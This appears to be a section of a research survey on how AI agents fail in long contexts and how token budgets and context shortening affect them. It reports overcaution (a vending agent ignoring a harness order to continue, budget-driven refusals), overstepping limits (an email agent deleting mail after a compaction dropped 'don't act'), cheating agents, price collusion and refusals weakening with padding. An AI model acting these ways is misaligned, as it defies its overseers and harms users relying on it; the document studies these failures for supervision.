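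In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided that the business had failed and closed it. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. The harness told it to continue its mission, but it replied that there was no longer any business to run. It had seen the instruction but didn't follow it because it had wrongly concluded that the business had failed, which made the goal seem impossible.

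Backlund and Petersson also examined whether agents failed when their memory filled up, by comparing the average day each model stopped selling with the average day its history reached the 30,000-token limit. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Memory filled (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |
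| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |

The correlation across all nine models was only 0.167, so Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length cannot be the whole explanation. Haiku's results support this, because the model stopped selling long before its memory was full.

The correlation is weak evidence because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rises to 0.81 without that model. Even that wouldn't show that full memories cause failures. Each run ended after at most 2,000 messages, so a model that used few messages per day would fill its memory on a later day and also have more days in which to sell. The sales column also includes runs in which the agent was still selling when the simulation ended.

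Context loss could still cause a failure that comes long after the memory fills. Once the memory is full, each new message pushes out an old one, and an agent may not need a lost detail until weeks later. But more memory did not solve the problem, as GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 10,000.

The current edition, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delivery problems, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A slide from a talk by Petersson, published by AI Engineer (2026), lists 2,000 turns for it and at most 175 for the other benchmarks shown. *AutoVend* (2026) describes an Arena version in which several agents compete, each with one machine.

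Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a recent contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Undercutting competitors can serve the goal of making money, so breaking the agreement was not necessarily drift. The average balance suggests that Opus 5 can keep a business going for a year, but it could hide runs that went badly wrong, and it doesn't show whether any such runs failed when the context was full.

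### Refusals in long contexts

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, even when the prompt doesn't tell them to. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested whether this training still works in long contexts. They gave agents harmful and harmless tasks with step-by-step instructions, then added up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. In the main experiment, this text was random tokens placed after the task.

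| Model | Success on harmless tasks | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | fell from 80% to 40% | rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | fell to zero | fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | fell by 10 percentage points | dipped slightly, then jumped near the context limit |
| GPT-5 | stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond | stayed very high |

The size of the fall in Grok's refusal rate is uncertain. The abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but according to the results section the rate halved, which would make it about 40%. DeepSeek's results are also hard to interpret, because the paper reports a test with 200,000 tokens of padding but lists the model's context window as 128,000 tokens.

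A change in refusal rate does not by itself show that a model has become safer or more dangerous. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but it also completed only half as many harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its refusals. With 800,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than with 200,000 but performed even worse. Grok refused less often but could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so it had also lost much of its ability to do harm.

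The position and type of the added text also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok deteriorated more slowly when the text came before the task. GPT-4.1-nano did better with passages of fiction than with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. An investigation fills the context with log entries and the agent's own reasoning, which may have different effects. A security team that tests refusals only at the start of a run could miss a model that later refuses to analyse malware or becomes more willing to follow a harmful request.

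## What a token budget limits and what it costs

Companies limit how many tokens an agent can use because they pay for each one and because long runs tend to go wrong more often. "Token budget" can refer to several different settings. Suppose the agent investigating the security alert is searching the login records as it nears its limit. One setting cuts off its output mid-sentence when it reaches the limit, while another gives it a countdown as it works, so it may already be writing its report by then.

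### Four kinds of limit

The context window limits the total text the model receives and generates in each call. A response cap limits only the generated text, including the reasoning. An effort setting guides how much work the model does without fixing a number of tokens. A task budget covers a whole run, which may take hundreds of calls.

| Limit | What the model receives | What happens at the limit |
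|---|---|---|
| Context window | Nothing, unless the provider or harness adds a count | The output stops |
| Response cap | Nothing, unless the provider or harness adds a count | The output stops |
| Effort setting | An instruction to do more or less work | There is no fixed limit |
| Task budget | A countdown of the remaining tokens | The model should finish, but can go over |

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, lists effort levels from "none" to "xhigh" (extra high). The default is "medium" for GPT-5.5 and "high" for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes effort as soft guidance and the response cap as a strict limit.

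Anthropic also offers task budgets, which are in beta. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, but Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt. Only the response cap is enforced, and it applies to each call separately, so an agent with a cap of 128,000 tokens could in principle generate 25.6 million tokens over 200 calls. A company that needs a firm limit on a whole run has to make its harness add up the tokens and stop calling the model.

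Budgets also differ in what they count. In an example from Anthropic, an agent with a 100,000-token budget checks code for security problems. It generates 5,000 tokens, reads a 2,800-token result, generates another 4,000, reads 1,200 more and writes a 6,000-token report. It has then used 19,000 tokens and has 81,000 left. The harness resends the history with each call, but the budget counts each piece of text only once.

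*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a different rule, which counts the agent's own reasoning and code against the budget but not the results it reads. The 173,000-token list of log entries in the password case would therefore use none of the budget, whereas under Anthropic's rule it would use up a 100,000-token budget in one step, so the agent would have a reason to ask for the number of entries instead.

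### From thinking budgets to adaptive thinking

Anthropic used to let developers set a token budget for the model's thinking in each response. *Extended thinking* describes this budget as a target, since the model could stop well before reaching it and only the response cap was strict. Anthropic discourages the setting on Claude 4.6 models, and models from 4.7 onwards reject it.

Its replacement is adaptive thinking, in which the model decides whether and how long to think about each request. Developers influence this through the effort setting. The change saves tokens on easy steps but makes cost and delay harder to predict. At low effort, the model may not think at all about a request that looks easy. An empty search result can look easy to handle, even when the search failed and the agent should check why.

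Newer Claude models also keep their earlier thinking in the context, and Anthropic bills it as input on later calls. Anthropic says this does not hurt performance, but gives no figures. There is reason for caution, because many reasoning models in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues did worse when their context contained an earlier wrong solution.

### What resending the history costs

Suppose an investigation takes 200 steps and each adds 1,500 tokens to the record. If the harness resends the whole record every time, the model processes 1,500 tokens on the first call, 3,000 on the second, and 300,000 on the last. The total is

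1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 1,500 × 200 × 201 / 2 ≈ 30.2 million input tokens

The cost grows with the square of the number of steps, so an investigation twice as long costs about four times as much.

If the harness cuts the context to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 100,000, the first cut comes after 67 steps, when the model has processed 3.42 million tokens. The model processes another 3.35 million in each of the next two 60-step stretches and 0.27 million in the last 13 steps, for a total of about 10.4 million. After the first cut, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

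| | Full history | Context cut at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens over 200 steps | 30.2 million | 10.4 million |
| Input tokens over 400 steps | 120.3 million | 21.3 million |
| Longest context in the 200-step run | 300,000 | about 100,000 |

These totals leave out the tokens the model processes to write the summaries. If it reads the full 100,000 tokens before each of the three cuts, that adds only 0.3 million.

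Caching lowers the price of the unchanged text that the harness resends. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 200-step run with the full history costs as much as 3.3 million ordinary input tokens, and the run with the shortened context costs as much as 1.3 million. Shortening still saves money, but the full history with caching is cheaper than the shortened context without it.

Caching does not make the context any shorter, so at step 200 the model still has 300,000 tokens in front of it.

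Changing a budget can undo the saving from prompt caching. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic raised the thinking budget from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens on the third request. The second request had reused 1,370 cached tokens, but the third reused none because changing the budget had changed the prompt. Task budgets have the same problem if the harness sends an updated remaining total with every call. Anthropic recommends setting the total once and letting its servers track what remains.

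There is an exception when the harness itself summarises the history, because Anthropic's servers then have no record of how many tokens the agent had already used. If the agent used 45,000 of its 128,000 tokens in the text the harness removes, the harness has to send 83,000 as the remaining budget, or the countdown restarts at 128,000.

### When the tokens run out

A model reasons before it writes its visible answer, so it can use its whole token budget without producing any visible text. OpenAI marks such a response "incomplete" and still charges for the input and the reasoning. In one of its examples, a model generates 1,186 tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, it would probably have produced no visible text. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start using these models.

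Claude's output also stops if it reaches the response cap or the end of the context window. If this happens soon after a tool call, the response may end with a short notice that part of it was interrupted, but that notice is blank under the default display setting on recent models. The harness can still detect the interruption from a separate code Anthropic returns, which gives the reason the output stopped.

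An interrupted response can become a false finding if the harness ignores this code. Suppose the agent runs out of tokens while reasoning about the results of its login search. If the harness passes on the blank response as the agent's finding, the next agent may conclude that there were no suspicious logins.

A task budget is meant to prevent such abrupt endings by giving the model time to summarise what it has found. But an earlier version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warned that a clearly insufficient budget, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, could make Claude refuse the task, sharply reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. The current version omits the warning and doesn't say whether newer models behave differently.

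### Whether more reasoning improves the answer

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In the simplest task, the model was told that it had an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. In its written reasoning, the model often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

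To vary the length, the researchers asked for a certain amount of reasoning in one test, and in the other they let the model answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but it showed no such fall when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. An answer may be long because the model is already confused, so the ranked answers don't show that extra reasoning caused the errors. The drop in Claude's accuracy is stronger evidence because it appeared in both tests.

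Longer reasoning also led some models to rely on the wrong evidence. Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from information about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, but the model gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer. Giving the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this. In an investigation, showing an agent a known case of routine monitoring might similarly keep it from building theories around irrelevant details.

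Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to reveal failures, and the models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests no matter how long they reasoned. Their results show that more reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

How much an agent reasons matters less than whether it reasons instead of looking at the evidence. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) call it overthinking when an agent relies on its own predictions although it could act and see what happens. The agent may keep planning without acting, issue several dependent commands without waiting for the first result, or end the task because it expects a certain outcome. The agent investigating the security alert would be overthinking if it reasoned that a monitoring job must run on a schedule and closed the case without retrieving the log.

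One study tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified and used a language model to score each run for overthinking, with no information about whether the repair had worked. Models with higher overthinking scores repaired fewer faults. This doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, since an agent may plan more because it is stuck.

At its low effort setting, OpenAI's o1 scored higher for overthinking than at high effort (2.77 against 2.43 out of 10) and repaired fewer faults.

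| o1 setting | Faults repaired | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run at high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |
| One run at low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Two runs at low effort, keeping the one with less overthinking | 27.3% | $800 |
| Three runs at low effort, keeping the one with least overthinking | 30.3% | $1,200 |

Several cheap attempts can therefore match one expensive attempt if there is a good way to pick the best of them. The harness mattered more than effort. When Cuadron and colleagues let o1 call tools through its built-in format, it repaired 47.7% of the faults at high effort, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05.

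Experiments from 2026 confirm that more effort helps agents only sometimes. In *Reveree*, agents had to work out how programs function without the original code. *SWE-Test* asked agents to find inputs that expose security flaws, with or without feedback on their attempts. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* gave agents reports of faults that did not exist and measured how often they left the code alone.

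| Test and model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reveree*, Claude Opus | 51.7% | – | 48.3% | 44.8% |
| *SWE-Test* with feedback, GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 28.3% | 38.3% | – |
| *SWE-Test* without feedback, GLM-5.1 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 18.3% | – |
| *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% | 63.3% | 64.3% | 65.8% |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Claude's scores are consistent with 15, 14 and 13 successes on 29 problems. If so, its whole decline comes from two problems. Two other models in *Reveree* did best at the highest setting. The rise for GPT-5.4 mini is also within the margin of error, and changing the prompt made more difference than raising the effort.

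On ten legal tasks in *Parthenon Law* (2026), GPT-5.5 improved from medium to high effort and then got worse at extra high. On a few tasks, the top setting cut accuracy by more than half because the extra reasoning reinforced a wrong approach. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two programming tasks at all five effort levels, so more effort could not have raised its score. On one of those tasks, the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

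Effort is therefore a poor substitute for testing. OpenAI itself recommends its extra-high setting only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit.

### Agents that know what they have left

A larger allowance does little if the agent stops early. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. On BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro used only about 14 searches on average. It often concluded that it had found the answer or was stuck, and it had no information on how much of its allowance remained.

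The researchers then added a note after each tool result that listed the calls used and remaining.

| Allowance for each tool | Agent sees what remains | Correct answers | Searches used | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

With the note, agents with an allowance of 10 did about as well as agents with an allowance of 100 and no note, and cost 31% less. Across three models and three sets of questions, the note raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The gain was consistent but small, and the count may not explain all of it, because the agents also received advice on how to use their allowance.

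An agent that knows how many tokens it has left may still misjudge how many it needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed each model its own run up to a given step and asked how much more it would need to finish, or whether it could no longer succeed. In all four test environments, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that later failed, they still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the tokens. Models that completed more tasks were not much better at these estimates.

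Lin and colleagues calculate that stopping a run as soon as the model declares it hopeless would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs. Overall success rates would drop by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The loss could be greater in longer investigations, because each extra step is another chance to give up by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly declared success impossible in 2.2% of its judgements on runs that succeeded. If these mistakes were independent, an agent that made 50 such judgements would have a 67% chance of abandoning a good run. The mistakes probably cluster in certain runs, which would make the risk smaller. A harness could reduce it further by asking a person before it stops the agent.

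### Budgets as stopping points

A strict budget could make an agent easier to supervise. If the agent has to stop and report after every 50,000 tokens, a person can check its findings before it builds on them, and has less to read each time. A stop soon after the failed login search would give someone a chance to notice that the agent had no evidence about logins before it used the search result to explain the activity on the backup server.

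The experiments support stopping unusually long runs. *Reveree* describes its long runs as failures that continue without progress, and Lin and colleagues found that agents are slow to recognise failure. A supervisor should therefore check whether the agent has found new evidence since the previous stopping point, and not rely on its assurance that it has nearly finished.

The case for frequent stops is weaker. Splitting a 300,000-token investigation into six parts doesn't make it shorter, and someone has to remember what happened in the earlier parts. A token limit may also stop the agent at a bad moment, such as after it has run a query but before it has read the result.

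A tight budget can also make the agent conclude too soon. If a budget had prompted the agent in the password case to stop after its second query, the agent would have answered the original question correctly but missed the exposed password. The record would have been short and easy to review, but nothing in it would have shown what was missing.

Checking is an obvious thing to cut when tokens are short, because the agent already has an answer. It also uses a lot of tokens. In AgentHallu, step-by-step checks more than tripled GPT-5's token use.

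Saving tokens can create more work for people, too. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compared 18 programming runs by Claude Opus 4.7 at high effort with 18 at extra-high effort. At the higher setting, the share of runs that were perfect without correction rose from 28% to 89%, and the number of corrective prompts fell from 16 to 3. The study was observational and covered only one kind of task, but it suggests that companies that lower the effort setting should also count the time their staff spend on corrections.

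A token budget meant to prevent runaway costs needs to be larger than one meant to prompt regular reviews. Anthropic suggests starting with a total that would cover 99% of a company's usual tasks. An agent would rarely reach that limit, so the limit would create few stopping points. For regular reviews, the company would need a smaller allowance for each stretch of work, with tokens reserved for checking and an easy way for a supervisor to grant more.

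Telling an agent to continue does not always give it many more tokens to work with. In Anthropic's system, a new user message starts a new task budget, but for now the countdown still includes earlier text that remains in the context. An agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens and 80,000 tokens of history would have only about 20,000 left for new work. It might stop again almost at once, or rush to a conclusion despite being asked to look further.

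## Shortening the context: summaries, deletion and sub-agents

A harness can give an agent with 80,000 tokens of history more room to work by shortening that history. It can replace old text with a summary, delete part of it, or pass some of the work to a sub-agent, which has its own context and returns only a result. Each method loses different information.

Suppose the record of the security alert contains the engineer's limit on logins to other machines, the error message from the failed search for logins that used the exposed password, and the 3 a.m. login to the backup server. The agent wrote that the 3 a.m. login was probably maintenance, but that it had not checked this.

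| Part of the record | Summary of the whole record | Deletion of old tool results | Sub-agent that checks the logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on logging in | Survives only if the summary repeats it | Survives in the engineer's message | The main agent keeps it, but the sub-agent may not receive it |
| Failed search | May turn into "no logins found" | The query survives, but the error does not | Lost unless the sub-agent reports it |
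| Doubt about the 3 a.m. login | May turn into "maintenance" | Survives unless the harness also deletes reasoning | Lost unless the sub-agent reports it |

If the agent notices the gap, it can search the logins again or look for planned maintenance. But no log contains the engineer's limit, so an agent that loses it can only get it back by asking.

### Compaction

According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), compaction usually starts when the context window is 90% to 95% full. The harness asks the model to summarise its work, then starts a new context with the summary. *Compaction*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a default request that covers the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps and other context to preserve. The software can also warn the model to save notes before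 compaction.

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer compaction on their servers. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two versions, both in beta. One starts when the context passes a threshold, which developers can set at 50,000 tokens or more. The other runs when the developer's code requests it, so the harness can compact after the agent has finished with a question instead of halfway through it.

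OpenAI's *Compaction* describes an automatic version that produces an encrypted item, so developers can't check what it kept. *Compact a response* documents a separate command that returns all the user's messages followed by one compaction item. With this command, the engineer's limit would survive word for word, but the failed search and the doubt about the 3 a.m. login would survive only if the compaction item kept them. With the automatic version, OpenAI allows developers to drop everything before the latest compaction item. If they do, the limit would also survive only if that item kept it.

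In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a summary omits such a limit. They asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and the next message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent had deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions.

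The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, which is still high given that the agent had just received the instruction.

In a larger set of tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average, whereas Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in 44 real programming sessions. Differences in method may partly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues relied mostly on open models to write the summaries, and they built many of their test conversations by joining unrelated ones, so a rule from the beginning could easily look obsolete. But even with real instructions from software projects, no method they tested kept more than 28.6%.

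Even the 81% is less reassuring than it looks, because the summaries in the programming sessions dropped 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6.2% of instructions about what to build. The engineer's limit, to leave other machines alone, is the kind of instruction that was dropped more often.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a program without its source code, under three rules against cheating. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that disappears is unlikely to return. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Some agents cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so the missing rules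 can't be the reason.

A harness can avoid much of this loss by storing instructions separately and adding them to every summary. When Wang and colleagues did this, more than 90% of the instructions survived.

### Deleting old results and old reasoning

A harness can delete text by a fixed rule, without using a model to decide what matters. In one method that Salle and colleagues tested, the harness keeps roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of tool results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. It does this after each agent turn, but only if doing so would free at least 20,000 tokens. The name and parameters of every tool call remain, so the agent can see that it searched the logins and can repeat the search.

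This method removes the evidence but keeps the agent's interpretation of it. If the agent misread the failed search and wrote "no logins found", that sentence stays in the context after the error message is removed. The agent then has less reason to repeat the search than if it had written nothing.

Anthropic's *Context editing* lets developers clear old tool results, old thinking, or both. Clearing thinking can do more harm with some models. When Salle and colleagues deleted earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing machine-learning papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same.

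In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to write a brief conclusion after each stretch of rough work. Deleting the rough work cut the context by 85% but lowered performance on mathematics by 8.67%. In an investigation, deleting it may also remove the only mention that a finding is uncertain.

### Context-Folding

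An agent can also keep text out of its main context by moving subtasks into temporary ones, as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. In their system, Context-Folding, a tool called "branch" opens the temporary context, and "return" closes it and sends a message back to the main context. The harness then removes everything in between:

F(a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, a₃, o₃, a₄, o₄) = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₄)

Here a₂ opens the branch and a₄ closes it. Suppose the agent opens the branch to look for logins with the exposed password, and its search at a₃ returns an error message, o₃. If the agent closes the branch by reporting that there were no logins, o₄ carries that claim into the main context without the error.

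The branch begins with the same text as the main context, so it would include the engineer's limit. A sub-agent that starts with an empty context receives the limit only if the main agent passes it on.

Folding did not work well until Sun and colleagues trained the model to use it.

| Agent | Largest context (tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, untrained | 327,680 | 47.8% | 55.2% |
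| Folding, untrained | 32,768 | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Full history, standard training | 327,680 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries, standard training | 32,768 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, standard training | 32,768 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, special training | 32,768 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The special training penalised the agent for doing lengthy work in the main context once it was more than half full, for straying from the subtask inside a branch, and for failed tool calls. With standard training, folding beat the full history by only 2.7 points on the research questions (four questions out of 150) and scored a point lower on the software faults. Most of folding's advantage therefore came from teaching the model when to open a branch and what to report back. After the special training, the main context on research questions averaged under 8,000 tokens, although the agent processed more than 100,000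 in total.

### Search agents that stop too soon

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how search agents fail when they keep their full history. They ran four open models on three sets of research questions, five times each, with at most 100 turns per run. They left out models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 because their providers usually encrypt the reasoning.

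Xia and colleagues sorted the runs into four end states. The table shows how often two of the models reached each one on BrowseComp.

| End state | What happened | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up | The agent wrote that it could not solve the question and gave no clear answer | 19.8% | 38.6% |
| Uncertain answer | The agent gave an answer, but its last reasoning admitted unresolved doubts | 35.8% (2.2% right, 33.6% wrong) | 23.6% (4.0% right, 19.6% wrong) |
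| Confident answer | The agent's last reasoning treated every condition as met | 44.4% (32.8% right, 11.6% wrong) | 37.8% (29.8% right, 8.0% wrong) |
| No answer | The agent ran out of context or turns | 0% | 0% |

A model assigned these labels, and it agreed with human experts on 98.7% of a sample of 300 runs.

None of these runs ended because the agent filled its context window. Qwen3.5 accepts 256,000 tokens and GLM-4.7 about 200,000, but the agents often gave up or settled for a doubtful wrong answer long before reaching those limits. Xia and colleagues call both outcomes inconclusive search failures, and they made up 53.4% of Qwen3.5's runs and 58.2% of GLM-4.7's. They were also common when a model failed a question that it answered correctly in at least four out of five attempts, so the agents were abandoning questions they could solve.

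Dead ends may encourage this. Xia and colleagues had a model mark every step at which the agent was stuck or making no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with more of these steps generally ended in these failures more often. This does not prove that the record of dead ends causes an agent to stop, because hard questions produce both more dead ends and more failures.

Telling the agent to continue made almost no difference. Xia and colleagues did this up to twice per run when an agent gave up or gave a doubtful wrong answer. On BrowseComp, the share of inconclusive failures fell from 53.4% to 53.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7, a drop of two runs out of 500 in each case. On the other question sets, it fell by at most 0.2 points. A supervisor who finds that an agent has given up probably has to change the agent's context, not just ask it to try again.

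### What seven methods changed

Xia and colleagues then tested seven ways of shortening the context. Three replaced the history with a summary, three deleted old tool results, and one used sub-agents in the style of Context-Folding. These are the results on BrowseComp.

| Method | Qwen3.5: correct | Tool calls | No answer | GLM-4.7: correct | Tool calls | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
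| Full history | 35.0% | 21.7 | 0% | 33.8% | 27.7 | 0% |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 38.0% | 49.0% | 62.8 | 41.6% |
| Summary every 10 turns | 46.6% | 53.7 | 38.4% | 44.0% | 65.3 | 48.8% |
| Summary when the agent is stuck | 45.8% | 53.4 | 37.0% | 46.8% | 58.6 | 43.4% |
| Delete all results but the last | 44.6% | 40.8 | 17.0% | 46.0% | 46.3 | 10.2% |
| Keep results from the last 3 turns | 43.8% | 40.5 | 4.2% | 42.0% | 50.3 | 5.8% |
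| Keep the last 3 turns, plus summaries | 48.2% | 46.8 | 17.6% | 44.6% | 50.1 | 12.8% |
| Sub-agents | 54.0% | 57.4 | 30.4% | 44.0% | 65.8 | 42.6% |

Every method raised accuracy here but also made the agents search more. With sub-agents, Qwen3.5's accuracy rose from 35.0% to 54.0%, but its tool calls rose from 21.7 to 57.4 per question, and 30.4% of its runs reached a limit without an answer.

Inconclusive failures fell from 53.4% of Qwen3.5's runs to 6.4%. Confident wrong answers fell much less, from 11.6% with the full history to about 9.2%. A supervisor would see far fewer admissions of failure and many more unfinished runs, but nearly as many wrong answers that look right.

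Xia and colleagues conclude that shortening the context helps mainly because an agent that sees fewer dead ends is less likely to stop searching. Searching for longer does not always improve accuracy, though. When Qwen3.5 summarised its history at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, it made 38% more tool calls, but accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, which is within the variation between runs. The share of runs without an answer rose from 16.0% to 38.0%.

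The best method depends on the model. On BrowseComp, GLM-5.0 answered 60.0% of the questions correctly with sub-agents and 54.2% when it kept the last three turns plus summaries. Qwen3.5 also did best with sub-agents. For GLM-4.7, sub-agents had the lowest average accuracy of the seven methods across the three question sets, at 57.5%. Keeping the last three turns plus summaries averaged 60.2%.

Xia and colleagues attribute this to GLM-4.7's weaker ability as an agent. But with its full history, GLM-4.7 scored only 1.2 points below Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, and three models are too few to establish a rule. Sun and colleagues' results suggest another possible explanation, that some models were better trained to hand over work.

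### Several attempts instead of a shorter context

A company could use the extra tool calls to make several complete attempts at the same question. Xia and colleagues ran eight attempts per question with the full history, then chose an answer by majority vote or from the shortest attempt, measured in tokens or turns. Before choosing, they discarded attempts in which the agent gave up or expressed doubts in its last reasoning, unless that would have discarded all of them.

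Discarding these runs raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the selection method. The gain was larger on BrowseComp, where agents often gave up. With majority voting, Qwen3.5's accuracy on that benchmark rose from 52.7% to 62.3%.

Xia and colleagues also combined repeated attempts with shortened contexts. For the same number of tool calls, the best shortening method beat keeping the full history on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus. On the third benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, keeping the full history did as well or better. Agents gave up less often on those questions, so there was less for shortening to correct.

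Discarding doubtful runs does not remove confident mistakes. On xbench-DeepSearch, about 31% of Qwen3.5's confident answers were wrong.

### One model on two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can affect a score. In this benchmark, models have to work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

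ARC Prize designed its Standard harness to treat all providers alike. The model has to decide what to write in its notes, and the harness carries them forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

| Effort setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
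| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is at least 35.9 points at every setting in the table. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly affected the score. On games the model solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens.

The whole gap cannot be attributed to compaction alone, because the Provider Adapter also keeps reasoning from one request to the next. An earlier test also combined both changes. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the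 history instead, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI gives no score for either change alone.

Keeping the reasoning adds text to the context, so part of the gain may come from deleting less. OpenAI also trains its models with both features, so the models are at a disadvantage on a harness without those features. OpenAI has a commercial interest in recommending its own interface, but ARC Prize reports the same kind of improvement for Astra.

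The Provider Adapter scores better than the Standard harness, but a supervisor cannot read the reasoning it preserves, as they can the notes that the Standard harness carries forward.

### When a shorter context does harm

These gains seem to conflict with Mittal's finding that success fell faster when agents worked from a shortened history. Differences between the tasks explain much of this. A search agent can try another route if one fails, so a shorter context can help by letting it search for longer. Mittal's models had to carry out a fixed series of dependent operations, so extra attempts could not make up for a wrong record.

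The effect of shortening the context also depends on whether the agent can find the missing information again. Salle and colleagues cite an experiment with a GPT-5-based agent that compacted its context. Its score was 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where an agent needs nearly all of the input to work out the answer.

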